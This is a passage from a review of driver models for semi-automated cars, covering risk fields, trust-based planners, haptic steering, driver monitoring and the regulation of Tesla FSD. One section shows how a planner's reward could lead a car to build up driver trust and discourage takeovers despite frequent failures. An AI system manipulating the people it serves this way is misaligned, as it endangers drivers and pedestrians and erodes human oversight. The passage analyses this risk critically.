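People misjudge some dangers, and a car that scores risk as they do will misjudge them too. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review of driver models, counts the ability to capture such biases as a strength of risk fields. People tend to overestimate the danger of a head-on collision and underestimate danger from the side. Capturing these biases is useful for predicting what drivers will do, but less useful for deciding how a car should drive. The commuter's car drifts sideways towards lorries, and a reward function that faithfully copies human judgement could penalise this error too little. A manufacturer could use the human score for comfort and keep a separate minimum distance for safety.

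The review also warns that engineers have to fit a risk field to each driver, that the field only reacts to what is already there, and that adding up the risks from several objects may be too simple. *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields* (2022) fits the risk functions to people's driving on a simulated course with obstacles. The fitted model predicted where they would go reasonably well, but was less accurate about when they would speed up or brake.

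Assistance may also change the field. Kolekar and colleagues developed theirs for unassisted driving, but they suggest that steering guidance makes drivers more certain of where the car will go. This would narrow the drivers' field and let them drive faster before reaching the threshold, which agrees with the guidance experiment, where people sped up. But nobody has measured the field with guidance on, and a researcher who can choose how much it narrows can explain almost any increase in speed.

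### Inferring the reward function from driving

The risk field starts with a theory of what drivers care about and uses data to set a few numbers. Inverse reinforcement learning relies more on data. Engineers list things that might matter, such as speed, the gap ahead and the distance from the lane edge, and the program finds a weight for each. It starts with trial weights, works out which driving would score best with them, and compares this with recordings of human driving. If people kept longer gaps than the program predicted, it gives the gap more weight and repeats the process.

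This can pick up preferences that have nothing to do with danger. But several sets of weights may explain the same driving equally well, and the method depends on an assumption about why people act as they do. Suppose correcting a drift takes the commuter one unit of effort and spares her *w* units of discomfort. Then *w* is probably more than 1 if she corrects the drift, and less than 1 if she sees it and leaves it. If she didn't correct it because she was looking at her phone, her inaction isn't evidence about *w*, but a program built on the assumption that she was watching will still estimate *w* as less than 1.

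Engineers who fit a risk field to supervised driving would have the same problem, because the driver's risk threshold would seem to have risen. They can reduce the problem by fitting the field to her manual driving from before she had the automation. The two methods can also be combined, and Kolekar and colleagues suggest giving perceived risk to a learning program as one of the factors it can weigh.

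A different approach is to doubt the reward function engineers have written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written function as evidence of what its designers wanted rather than a complete statement of it. The function is good evidence for the situations the designers had in mind, but weak evidence for others. Melman and colleagues cite the paper among ways to learn preferences after a car is in use.

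Suppose engineers write a penalty for takeovers while testing with watchful professionals. In those tests, cars with few takeovers also make few errors, so the engineers would have written the same penalty whichever of the two they wanted. Relaxed commuters can let errors pass without taking over, so a car could have few takeovers and still make many errors. A program designed to be cautious and to allow for both goals would choose driving that keeps both takeovers and errors low. This only works if the program can represent "few errors" as a goal the engineers might have had, and if the car can detect an error without a takeover. The risk field could provide one way to detect such errors.

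### Models in which drivers choose where to look

The risk field assumes that the driver knows where everything is, which suits an attentive driver better than someone who supervises a car and sometimes looks away. Active-inference models treat looking as part of driving. In these models, a driver predicts what will happen, prefers some outcomes to others, and chooses actions that make the preferred outcomes likely while reducing uncertainty. A driver who is unsure what is behind therefore has a reason to glance at the mirror, even though the glance doesn't move the car.

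Such a model would predict that the commuter looks at the road less after weeks of good driving by the car, because she expects to learn little from looking. This resembles the explanation based on trust, but the model could also give a probability for each glance. To test the model for this purpose, researchers would have to compare its predictions with where drivers look over weeks of supervising a car. A good match with how people steer or brake in a single drive would not be enough.

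### Who kept the risk down?

Melman and colleagues concede that a score for the driver and the car together does not necessarily separate what each contributed. Even a perfect measure of felt risk would not solve this problem. In this invented example, the risk stays at 2,500 while the driver withdraws.

| | Risk with the car's steering alone | Risk with both | Removed by the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
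| First month | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| After several updates | 2,600 | 2,500 | 100 |

A reward function that uses only the middle column treats the two periods as equally good. The test-track trial suggests a way to estimate the other two columns. Kolekar and colleagues recalculated the risk in the manual laps as if the driver had kept the wheel straight, which showed how much the steering had reduced it. Engineers could do something similar for a semi-automated car by leaving only the driver's part of the steering out of the calculation. They would need to measure the force of the driver's hands on the wheel and predict what the car would have done without that force.

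Even then, a small contribution from the driver would be as ambiguous as a low takeover rate, because either the driver could be inattentive or the car could need no help. Engineers could tell which only at moments when the car alone would have exceeded the threshold, and those moments become rarer as the car improves.

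## Can a car predict how its driver will adapt and plan for it?

A risk field can estimate how dangerous a gap feels to a driver, but it can't predict what she will do after her car has kept that gap for three months. The second remedy Melman, Beckers and Abbink proposed is to model the adaptation itself and have the car plan with that model. The car's planner, the software that predicts the results of several possible actions and picks the best, would then also predict the driver's response. She may resist within a second when the car turns the wheel, or stop watching long bends within months if the car handles a hundred of them well.

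Linda Ng Boyle, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, wrote in the abstract of a 2016 talk that modeling how drivers adapt is essential because their adaptation can cancel out the benefits designers intended.

### A speed rule from the steering-guidance experiment

The simulator experiment on steering guidance supplies numbers for a small illustration. People drove at 105.7 km/h on average without guidance and 113.3 km/h with continuous guidance. Suppose that drivers choose their speed so that this quantity stays constant:

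v × (1 − 0.067 × K)

v is the speed and K is the strength of the guidance, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The 0.067 comes from the two averages, since 1 − 105.7/113.3 ≈ 0.067, so full guidance makes any speed feel 6.7% slower than it is.

Take a driver who chooses 120 km/h unaided. With full, constant guidance she settles at 120/0.933 ≈ 128.6 km/h. If the guidance fades between 125 and 130 km/h, its strength in that range is (130 − v)/5, and her speed has to satisfy

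v × (1 − 0.067 × (130 − v)/5) = 120

The solution is about 126.3 km/h, where she still has 74% of the guidance. She would have less guidance and feel uncomfortable at a higher speed, and at a lower speed she would feel that she could comfortably go faster.

| Guidance | Predicted speed (km/h) |
|---|---|
| None | 120.0 |
| Constant, full strength | 128.6 |
| Constant, 60% strength | 125.0 |
| Fading from 125 to 130 km/h | 126.3 |
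| Fading from 100 to 130 km/h | 122.1 |

A planner that assumes a fixed driver predicts 120 km/h in every row. The road in the experiment ended in a bend that the car could take at about 125 km/h at most, so on a road like that, this planner predicts that she will get round the bend with any of these systems. A planner that uses the rule predicts that she will arrive too fast with full constant guidance or the steep fade, and can choose the gentler fade instead. Melman and colleagues suggested trying a wider fade but did not test one.

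However, the rule fails on the experiment's own data. For the average participant, it predicts 113.3 km/h with fading guidance too, because the help is still at full strength at that speed. Participants averaged 106.4 km/h, and 18 of the 24 drove slower than with continuous guidance, apparently because they expected to lose the help if they sped up. The rule does not account for this expectation. The researchers could not tell whether drivers held back consciously or from habit, in response to the forces on their hands.

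The theory behind it is also disputed, as the lane-width experiment by Melman and colleagues found no clear evidence that drivers hold a quantity constant.

### Drivers who learn how the car steers

A driver can also adapt by learning what the car does with her steering. Li, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving*, model this for a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Software mixes the driver's steering with its own:

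u = D × (driver's angle) + A × (automation's angle)

The weights D and A add up to 1, and u is the angle the car applies. Unlike in haptic shared control, the driver feels no force from the automation.

The model assumes that drivers steer by model predictive control. Fifty times a second, the simulated driver predicts where the car would go in the next second if she steered in various ways. She chooses the steering plan that minimizes the sum, over that second, of the squared error in the car's position and direction and the squared steering angle, which stands for effort. She then makes the first movement of that plan.

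Adaptation changes only how the driver predicts the car's path. Before adapting, she assumes that the car will do exactly what she steers. Once she has learnt the mixing formula, she includes it in her prediction.

Suppose the automation has not detected a box on the road. The driver wants the car to turn by 10 degrees, the automation wants it to go straight, and her weight D is 0.3. If she has not adapted, she turns the wheel by 10 degrees and the car turns by 3 degrees. If she has adapted and ignores effort, she turns the wheel by 33 degrees and the car turns by 10 degrees.

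Li and colleagues simulated an adapted and an unadapted driver at 72 km/h. On an ordinary road, the adapted driver steered less because she was counting on the car's help, and she kept to the path about as accurately. When the car failed to detect an obstacle, she steered harder than the unadapted driver and avoided it better. If her weight is zero, her best action in the model is to do nothing. A driver in this model can therefore stop steering without being bored or complacent, because her effort no longer makes a difference.

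The car can also use the model to detect when the driver disagrees with its path. In the simulation, the software compares the driver's steering with the steering the model predicts for a driver who agrees with that path. If the average difference over one second exceeds 0.1 radians (about six degrees), the software raises the driver's weight from 0.3 to 0.7. It detected the simulated driver's change of mind after one second, during which the car travelled 20 metres.

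This method can give more control to a driver who isn't watching the road. The software measures only the size of the difference, so a driver who stops steering on a bend because she is looking at her phone can also trigger the switch.

No person drove the system. Li and colleagues consider the model validated because the simulated drivers behaved as the researchers would intuitively expect, which is weak support. They also assume that the driver has already learnt the mixing formula exactly, so the model can't predict how long learning it takes or how a driver would behave just after an update changed it.

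### Trust as a hidden state

Other planners use a partially observable Markov decision process, which extends the decision process described earlier to include things the car cannot observe directly. One of these is how much the driver trusts the car, so the car keeps a probability for each possible level of trust and updates these probabilities with new evidence.

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, used this to choose routes. On the way, the car could meet a pedestrian crossing the road, an obstacle in its lane or an oncoming truck in the next lane. Trust runs from 1 to 7 and changes after each incident:

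next trust = α × trust + β + random variation

The values of α and β depend on the kind of incident and on whether the driver took over. Two further equations turn trust into a takeover decision:

b = S(k × trust + c)

probability of no takeover = S(b × gain + (1 − b) × loss)

Here b is the driver's belief that the car can handle the incident, k and c are fitted constants, and S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. For a pedestrian, the gain from a success is 3 and the loss from a failure is −9. A driver who is 90% sure the car can cope takes control 14% of the time, and one who is 70% sure takes control 65% of the time, so a fairly small loss of trust can lead to many more takeovers.

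The researchers fitted the model to answers from 100 people online, who watched driving videos with nine incidents each and said whether they would take over. Trust tended to rise when people left the car in control, and to stay level or fall when they took over. The model fitted their decisions better when it included trust.

When its model included the driver's trust, the planner chose a route with the truck first and the pedestrian last, whereas without trust it chose one with the pedestrian first and the truck last. Twenty-two people tried the routes in a moving simulator, 11 on each. Those on the trust-based route took over from the car less, trusted it more on average and generally gave more positive answers afterwards.

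This is a real test with people, but the simulated car never failed, and for ethical reasons none of the videos showed a crash or a near miss. The model therefore has no data on how trust changes after the car makes a dangerous mistake.

One of its predictions is also clearly wrong. For the truck, the gain is 1 and the loss is 0, so even a driver with complete faith in the car should take over 27% of the time. In the simulator, none of the 22 people took over. If each had a 27% chance of taking over, this would happen about once in a thousand experiments.

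Sheng and colleagues' model covers changes within a single trip. They cite a similar model by Akash, Jain and Misu, which tracks workload as well as trust in Level 2 driving.

### Noisy perception and slow reactions

A takeover can also go wrong because the driver misjudges the traffic or reacts too late. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) predict what happens in the seconds after a driver takes control in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*. Bounded rationality means choosing sensibly with limited information, time and attention. Their model includes three such limits.

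- **Noisy perception.** The driver misjudges the distance r to other vehicles. The typical error is √(n² + (g × r)²), up to a maximum, where n is the error at close range and g sets how quickly it grows. If n is 0.5 metres and the maximum is 3 metres, a vehicle 50 metres away appears about 1.1 metres too near or too far.
- **Fear of approaching objects.** The reward function subtracts c × tanh(1/τ), where τ is the estimated number of seconds until the driver reaches the vehicle ahead. A higher c makes her react more strongly to something that is closing in.
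- **Delay.** The car carries out each action up to two seconds after the driver has decided on it.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a simulated driver and changed these limits every half-second so that a single policy would cover many kinds of driver. To predict what a real person will do, the program keeps 20 guesses about that person's limits. It replays the last half-second of driving with each guess, gives more weight to the guesses that match what the person did, and simulates the next three seconds.

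The data came from 41 drivers aged 20 to 35. In a simulator built around a real car's cockpit, each driver took over from the car 32 times to get round roadworks on a motorway. Before each takeover, they had been watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading. The car gave them four to ten seconds' warning, but roughly 350 of the 1,312 takeovers ended in a collision.

The researchers tested the model on 200 of these collisions.

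| Collisions predicted at least | 0.5 s ahead | 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| With limits, updated for each driver | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Simulated driver without limits | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Assuming constant speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

These differences are large, but every case in the test ended in a collision, so a program that predicted a crash after every takeover would have scored 100%. Before a car could act on such predictions, its designers would need to know how often the model raises a false alarm when the driver is coping well.

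The researchers also checked the estimated limits against eye tracking. When the model's estimate of perceptual noise was unusually high, the driver's gaze was usually abnormal too. But gaze was classed as abnormal at least 35% of the time, and any overlap counted as a match, so many matches could be coincidence.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a car could adjust its help to the cause of the problem. If the driver is slow, it could keep the automation on a little longer or prepare the brakes. If she misjudges distances, it could simplify the display and recommend larger gaps. They have not tested any of this, and they leave long-term adaptation to future work.

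*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) uses a driver model built in ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking. At each step, the simulated driver checks the time gap to the car in front and how fast that gap is changing, then chooses an acceleration. This model too simulates a driver's reactions over moments rather than months.

### Planning around the car's effect on people

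A planner that accounts for its own influence looks for

the plan a with the highest R(a, h(a))

where R is the car's reward function and h(a) is how the model expects the person to respond to plan a. The guidance table above is a small example, in which a is the type of guidance and h(a) is the speed the driver settles at.

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced this approach for automated cars in 2016 and tested it with people in a simulator. They learned a reward function from human driving and assumed that the person would respond in whatever way scored best on it. When they wanted the car to get a human driver to cross a junction first, the planner achieved this by backing the car up slightly.

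Later planners of this kind also mostly deal with the drivers of other cars. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), automated cars are designed to arrange traffic so that more vehicles fit on the road. To keep the problem manageable, each car accounts for its influence on only one human driver.

In a simulation in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), a car whose reward function covered only its own goals changed lanes into a small gap and made the driver behind brake. The researchers then added a penalty for inconveniencing the other driver, measured by how much worse off that driver is than if the car had behaved differently. With a heavier penalty, the car left a larger gap and the other driver braked less.

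A car can also learn about people by influencing them. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car changes its driving to find out how fast a human driver would like to go. A passive car in the same simulation assigned increasing probability to a preferred speed of only 19.86 metres per second (about 71 km/h), which was too low, because it never acted in a way that would have revealed a higher preference. The active car raised the person's speed by 20% by probing and then influencing them.

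A passive car could make the same mistake about the commuter if she never corrects its one-second gap. It would learn more by offering her a longer gap for a few minutes, provided she notices.

### Are any of these models part of a car that keeps learning?

| Model | Time scale | Source of the driver model | Tested with people | What keeps changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver learns the car's steering (Li and colleagues) | One second, after learning is complete | Values chosen for simulation | No | The driver's share of control |
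| Hidden trust (Sheng and colleagues) | One trip | Answers from 100 people who watched videos | Yes, 22 in a simulator | The estimate of trust |
| Limited perception and reactions (Sun and colleagues) | Three seconds | Simulated training, adjusted to 41 drivers | Predictions only | The estimate of the driver's limits |
| Influence on other drivers | Seconds | Human driving in the 2016 work | Yes, in the 2016 work | In the 2023 planner, the estimate of desired speed |

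In all four families, the car may revise its estimate of the person, but it doesn't retrain its driving policy on the person's changed behaviour. Schwager and colleagues' function does learn from its driver after each trip, but it allows for late and excessive corrections in the same way for everyone and doesn't predict how a driver will change.

No published system appears to combine a model of long-term adaptation with a driving policy that keeps learning. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Lu Feng, who also worked on the trust-based planner, still listed steps toward such a system as research priorities in October 2026. Feng calls for planners that decide jointly how the car drives and how it communicates, and for studies that follow drivers through repeated use and software changes.

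Combining the two is hard because the planner has to predict how people will respond to software that nobody has driven yet. Feng recommends testing driver models on new people and on ways of interacting that were absent from their training data. The speed rule, for example, reproduces the averages it was made from, those for unaided driving and continuous guidance, but is off by about 7 km/h for fading guidance.

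### Months, individuals and false confidence

A model fitted to a short experiment may not predict well how drivers will behave over the following year. The paper on the speeding experiment says it is unknown how short-term adaptation relates to long-term adaptation. It cites a study by Mars and colleagues in which people drove faster as they gained experience, but that study covered 12 short laps over two days.

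Two versions of the trust equation can make similar predictions for the next few incidents but very different ones for the long run. Suppose a driver's trust is 4, and one model has α = 0.6 and β = 1.8 while another has α = 0.9 and β = 0.6. Both predict a trust of 4.2 after the next incident. After three incidents their predictions differ by only 0.15, which is hard to detect on a seven-point questionnaire. But the first model predicts that trust will eventually settle at 4.5, a moderate level, while the second predicts 6, at which the driver may stop checking the car.

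Researchers have modelled adaptation over longer periods where drivers have a clear goal. *An Adaptive Human Driver Model for Realistic Race Car Simulations* (Löckel, Ju and colleagues, 2022) uses data from professional racing drivers to build a simulated driver that corrects its errors and gets faster lap by lap. Unlike racing drivers, who all want a shorter lap time, commuters have no single goal that a model could assume.

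Drivers also differ in ways that are hard to predict from what a manufacturer might know about them. In the speeding experiment, neither how much people drove nor how often they admitted to traffic violations explained more than about 6% of the variation in their speed. Sheng and colleagues averaged over 100 people and say that a real car would need a model of each driver. Sun and colleagues adjust their model to the individual, but only for a few seconds at a time.

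It is hard for a car to fit a model to an individual driver because she is already adapting, and she may have changed again by the time the car has enough data. An update to the car can also suddenly make the model obsolete. Feng warns that a profile that works well on familiar trips may mislead both the driver and the car once the car's abilities change.

More data doesn't necessarily help if the model is wrong, as the passive car's growing confidence shows. A more cautious planner could keep several models of the driver and avoid any action that would be dangerous under any of them. For instance, the commuter may be content with the gap, or she may have stopped watching. If the planner can't tell which, it could keep the longer gap, which is safe in both cases, but this will sometimes annoy a driver who was paying attention all along.

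### Using the prediction to steer the driver

A car that can predict when its driver will take over can also plan to prevent the takeover. Whether that is good depends on the planner's reward function. Sheng and colleagues gave their planner 3 points when the car handled a pedestrian successfully, −9 when it failed and 0 when the driver took over. They wanted people to be able to read or use a phone. Their simulated car never failed.

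If a manufacturer used the same points for a car that fails with probability f, leaving the car in control would earn

3 × (1 − f) − 9 × f = 3 − 12 × f

on average. This is more than zero as long as f is below 25%. The planner would therefore prefer a driver who left the car in control to one who took over, even if the car mishandled one pedestrian in five. It could raise its score by choosing roads that build up her trust beforehand. Nobody would have to intend this, and the driver model could be perfectly accurate.

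A much larger penalty for failure would help, but the planner would also need a good estimate of how often the car fails. Engineers could also adapt the courtesy penalty to cover the car's own driver, so that the planner loses points for any plan likely to make her less vigilant than she would be otherwise. If a plan might change her tastes rather than her vigilance, engineers would again have to decide which of her preferences to use as the standard.

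It also matters whether the driver knows how the car is influencing her. In the speeding experiment, drivers knew that the fading guidance would disappear at high speed, and they liked it about as much as the continuous guidance. They rated their satisfaction at 0.88 and 0.79 on a scale from −2 to 2. If a car chose its route to keep the driver from taking over, without telling her, she would have no chance to object.

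## What can vehicle design and driver monitoring do when the models are wrong?

A car's model of its driver can be wrong in ways its designers did not foresee. The commuter's car may treat her as if she were watching the bend when she is reading a message, or as if she liked passing close to lorries when she has only stopped objecting. Designers can limit the harm by making the car's errors easy for her to notice and correct, and by having the car monitor whether she is paying attention.

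### Sharing the steering wheel

With an ordinary takeover, either the car steers or the driver does. In haptic shared control, both do, and the wheel settles where the forces from her hands and the car's motor balance its own tendency to return to the centre:

wheel angle = (driver's torque + motor's torque) / stiffness

Torque is turning force, and stiffness is how strongly the wheel pulls back to the centre. Suppose the stiffness is 2 newton metres per radian, and on a straight road the motor pushes towards the lorries with 0.2 newton metres. If the commuter lets it, the wheel turns by 0.1 radians, or about six degrees. To go straight, she has to push back with the same torque, and she feels a steady pull. She can also push half as hard and let the wheel turn about three degrees, without switching anything off.

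The car can measure this push, so she keeps giving it information without having to decide whether the drift is bad enough to justify a takeover. A takeover log would contain nothing about this stretch of road, but a record of the forces would show that she disagreed with the car, in which direction and how strongly.

If the car measures no force from the driver's hands, she may agree with its path or she may have stopped steering. A grip sensor can detect that she has let go, but not that she is holding the wheel and thinking about something else. She, in turn, can feel only the car's planned steering through the wheel. If its cameras miss a pedestrian, she feels nothing unusual unless she was expecting the car to swerve.

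### What happens when the guidance stops

Drivers may come to rely on the guidance forces. To find out what happens when the forces disappear, researchers from Munich and Delft had 32 people drive a simulator at a fixed 100 km/h, once without guidance and once with each of four kinds. They warned people that the guidance might shut down, but didn't say when. In every drive with guidance, it shut down about 1.5 seconds before a bend.

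Two of the four kinds of guidance worked continuously, one twice as strong as the other. The remaining two acted only when the software predicted that the car would be more than half a metre from the middle of the lane. The table includes the simpler of these two.

| | No guidance | Only beyond 0.5 m | Continuous | Continuous, double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the middle of the lane (cm) | 23 | 21 | 16 | 14 |
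| The same, if the driver let go of the wheel (cm) | – | 49 | 29 | 16 |
| Largest distance in a similar bend, guidance working (cm) | 44 | 42 | 34 | 27 |
| Largest distance in the bend after the shutdown (cm) | 46 | 46 | 56 | 68 |
| Steering speed in the similar bend (degrees per second) | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Steering speed after the shutdown (degrees per second) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Satisfaction (−2 to 2) | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

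Drivers stayed closest to the middle of the lane while the strong guidance was working and strayed farthest from it when the guidance stopped. They also turned the wheel more than twice as fast after the shutdown as they had in the similar bend, because they had to make large corrections themselves, but they recovered quickly. With the weaker continuous guidance, the farthest they strayed after the shutdown was not significantly different from the farthest they strayed when driving unaided.

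In the 400 metres after the shutdown, drivers who had used the strong version came within 3.7 seconds of leaving the lane on average, while unaided drivers on the same stretch came within 5.2 seconds. The researchers thought that driving without continuous guidance was more dangerous than losing it, because unaided drivers had come within about 2.4 seconds at some point in their drive. But that drive was nearly 11 kilometres long, which gave them more chances for a bad moment.

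The second row of the table matters most for keeping drivers involved. With the strong guidance, a car whose driver let go of the wheel would stay closer to the middle than people did when they steered unaided. Some drivers resisted this guidance, and others almost released the wheel. With the weaker guidance, a car whose driver let go would wander more than it does with an unaided driver. So haptic shared control can keep a driver steering only if the motor is weak enough that the car still needs her to steer.

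Guidance that acts only near the edge of the lane had no detectable aftereffect. But it was active less than 3% of the time, so most drivers did not notice when it failed, and some found it annoying when it acted. With the continuous versions, drivers usually noticed the failure at once.

Each drive lasted only about seven minutes, on an empty road, and the guidance failed completely. A learned policy is more likely to fail by gently guiding the driver to a slightly worse position, which this experiment did not test.

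### The case for combining the remedies

Melman, Beckers and Abbink claimed that "symbiotic driving", which combines all three remedies, works best, but they gave no figures to support this. The checkable evidence comes from studies of the individual remedies, mainly the simulator experiments on steering guidance and the risk-field trial on the Nissan test track.

These are reasonable grounds for trying the combination, but none of the studies tested it, and none used a car that learned from its driver. The evidence that the parts work better together is therefore much weaker than the evidence for some of the individual parts.

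### Telling the driver what the car has learned

A driver can feel through the wheel what the car is doing now, but not that its behavior has changed since last week. The drivers who tried Schwager and colleagues' learning function complained that it didn't explain its behavior. A useful message would include what has changed, where, and how to undo it. For example, the commuter's car could display a message that it now slows down earlier for her exit because she braked there on three trips, with an option to undo the change.

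Such a message is harder to write for a fleet update. The engineers may not know that the new policy drifts more on long bends, and a list of every change would be too long for anyone to read. The most important changes to mention are the ones that affect where the driver has to watch most closely.

The car could also recommend a change and let the driver decide whether to make it. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* (Melman, Weijerman and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with automatic changes to steering sensitivity, which is how far the front wheels turn for a given turn of the steering wheel. High sensitivity helps in sharp bends but makes it harder to hold a steady course on a straight road. Twenty-four people aged 22 to 30 drove a simulator at a fixed 100 km/h through slow traffic, along an empty straight road and round bends. They drove with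 low sensitivity, with high sensitivity, with automatic switching between the two, and with a button to switch it themselves. When they had the button, an arrow on the dashboard recommended a switch wherever the automatic version would have made one.

| | Low | High | Car switches | Driver switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on the straight road (1–7) | 1.42 | 2.21 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| Effort in bends (1–7) | 3.75 | 2.71 | 2.29 | 2.92 |
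| Sideways range in bends (m) | 3.31 | 2.84 | 2.81 | 3.27 |
| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 3.25 | 2.79 | 2.13 | 1.83 |

In the bends, people found driving easier and kept a steadier line when the car switched for them. Twelve of the 24 ranked automatic switching first, but ten ranked it third or fourth. Only four ranked the driver's button that low. When people had to choose between the two, 11 preferred to let the car decide and 13 to decide themselves.

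The researchers had chosen sensible places for the automatic version to switch, an advantage that a learning car would not have. Melman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which badly timed automatic changes increased people's workload. If the car's model is wrong, a driver who has to confirm each change can refuse it. This favours asking her about changes that can wait, such as a new following gap, but not about anything she would have to decide in the middle of a bend.

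But her confirmation is a weak check if she accepts whatever the car suggests. Most people in the experiment followed the arrow, and the researchers could not tell whether they agreed with it or just complied.

Drivers also learn about a car from what its maker says in public, which can weaken the effect of a careful dashboard message. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, the regulator lists 15 public statements by the company or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies that FSD can do more than it can. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Another accompanied a video of a driver making espresso and leaning back out of reach of the steering wheel while FSD was on.

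### Monitoring the driver

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive, and warns her if not. The simplest ones measure whether she is moving the wheel. Others use a camera to track her eyes and head. If she doesn't respond to the first message, the system typically adds a sound or a more urgent message, and eventually it may disable automated steering. In Europe, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach*, Tesla's system can warn an inattentive driver and then impose a temporary lock-out.

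Drivers adapt to these warnings too. IIHS reported in 2024 that people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month learned how its attention reminders worked. They responded early enough to avoid the stronger warnings and often kept doing other things, so the monitor would appear to be working if judged only by its warnings.

Suppose, for example, that a camera system warns the driver whenever she looks away for five seconds. If she alternates between looking at her phone for four seconds and at the road for one, she never gets a warning, although she is looking away 80% of the time. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 120 metres during each look at the phone. A system that instead allowed ten seconds of looking away in any 30 would limit her to a third of the time. She could adapt to this rule too, but only by looking at the road much more.

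Some drivers also deliberately defeat the monitors, but a monitor may fail to detect a driver who is not trying to evade it. Digital Trends (2026) reports that Tesla's camera monitoring does not work in poor light, according to the company's manual. When the system cannot detect the driver, the safest response is to treat the driver as possibly inattentive.

Driver monitoring can also help engineers choose which data a car learns from. If the commuter passes 100 long bends without a takeover but the camera shows her watching the road in only 30 of them, engineers could stop counting the other 70 as evidence that she approved of the car's driving. This would remove some of the bias from logs recorded after drivers became less vigilant, and it doesn't require a model of why she looked away. The remaining 30 would still be only weak evidence that she approved.

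Monitoring also produces sensitive data. The Department for Transport recommends that regulation protect these data, especially where they could raise a driver's insurance premium. Drivers who fear this may avoid the automation altogether, which is known as disuse.

The system's advice matters once it detects a problem. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that Tesla's cars have prompted drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". Automatic steering may well prevent some drowsy drivers from leaving the road, but it also gives them less to do when they are already struggling to supervise. If they fall asleep and wake up at their destination, they may conclude that it is safe to do this again. Advising them to stop and rest would avoid this.

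### Approval in Europe

The main international rule for these cars is UN Regulation 171, which covers "driver control assistance systems". These systems can control steering and speed together, but legally they only assist a human driver, according to a *Briefing* from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group. ETSC worries that such cars seem to drive themselves while the driver still has to supervise them perfectly.

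The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD under this regulation in April 2026. Popa reports that the assessment took 18 months and covered more than 400 requirements and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it ran extensive tests of its own and did not rely only on Tesla's data. It also says that driver assistance contributes to road safety when people use it properly.

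That last condition is difficult because many drivers don't meet it. Outsiders also can't check how RDW weighed the risk, because it has kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request, according to Popa (2026) in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* argues that some of FSD's functions appear to go beyond even the next amendments to Regulation 171.

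By late November, twelve EU countries allowed the system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) calculates that these countries have 28.6% of the EU's population. EU-wide approval needs at least 15 countries with 65% of the population. The responsible committee may vote when it meets on 15 December 2026, but *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the European Commission wants further safety changes first.

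One dispute in these negotiations concerns a setting that lets drivers choose how far the car will exceed the speed limit. Sweden's transport administration asked for its removal, warning in a letter quoted by Claims Journal (2026) that cars that systematically break speed limits could lose the expected safety benefits of automation. According to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*, Tesla agreed with Germany to reduce the maximum from 50% above the limit to 10%. A fixed cap like this still works if the car's model of what its driver wants is wrong, or if the car has itself got her used to going faster.

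### Investigations in the United States

In the US, regulators do not approve driver assistance before it goes on sale, but they can investigate it and require a recall. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. A software update made the warnings more prominent and could suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Digital Trends reports that four months later, NHTSA began checking whether the update was adequate, after crashes in cars that already had it.

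The largest current investigation concerns poor visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covering an estimated 3,203,754 Teslas. An engineering analysis is the second stage of a defect investigation. As Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains, it can end in a recall or with no finding of a defect.

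NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect that its cameras had poor visibility, or warned the driver only just before the collision. Tesla said that a later update might have affected three of the nine. The company also described gaps in its data, which NHTSA thinks may have led to under-reporting of such crashes.

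In July, NHTSA sent Tesla the letter mentioned above, with 24 requests for information. The agency noted that the drivers "may have been unaware" that the system was struggling or that they had to act. One request concerns a 2024 update that changed a warning about degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since people ignore alarms that sound too often. But drivers used to a red warning with a chime could easily miss a silent yellow one, even if they were as watchful as before.

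A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, covers about 2.9 million Teslas and more than 50 reports of traffic violations with FSD on.

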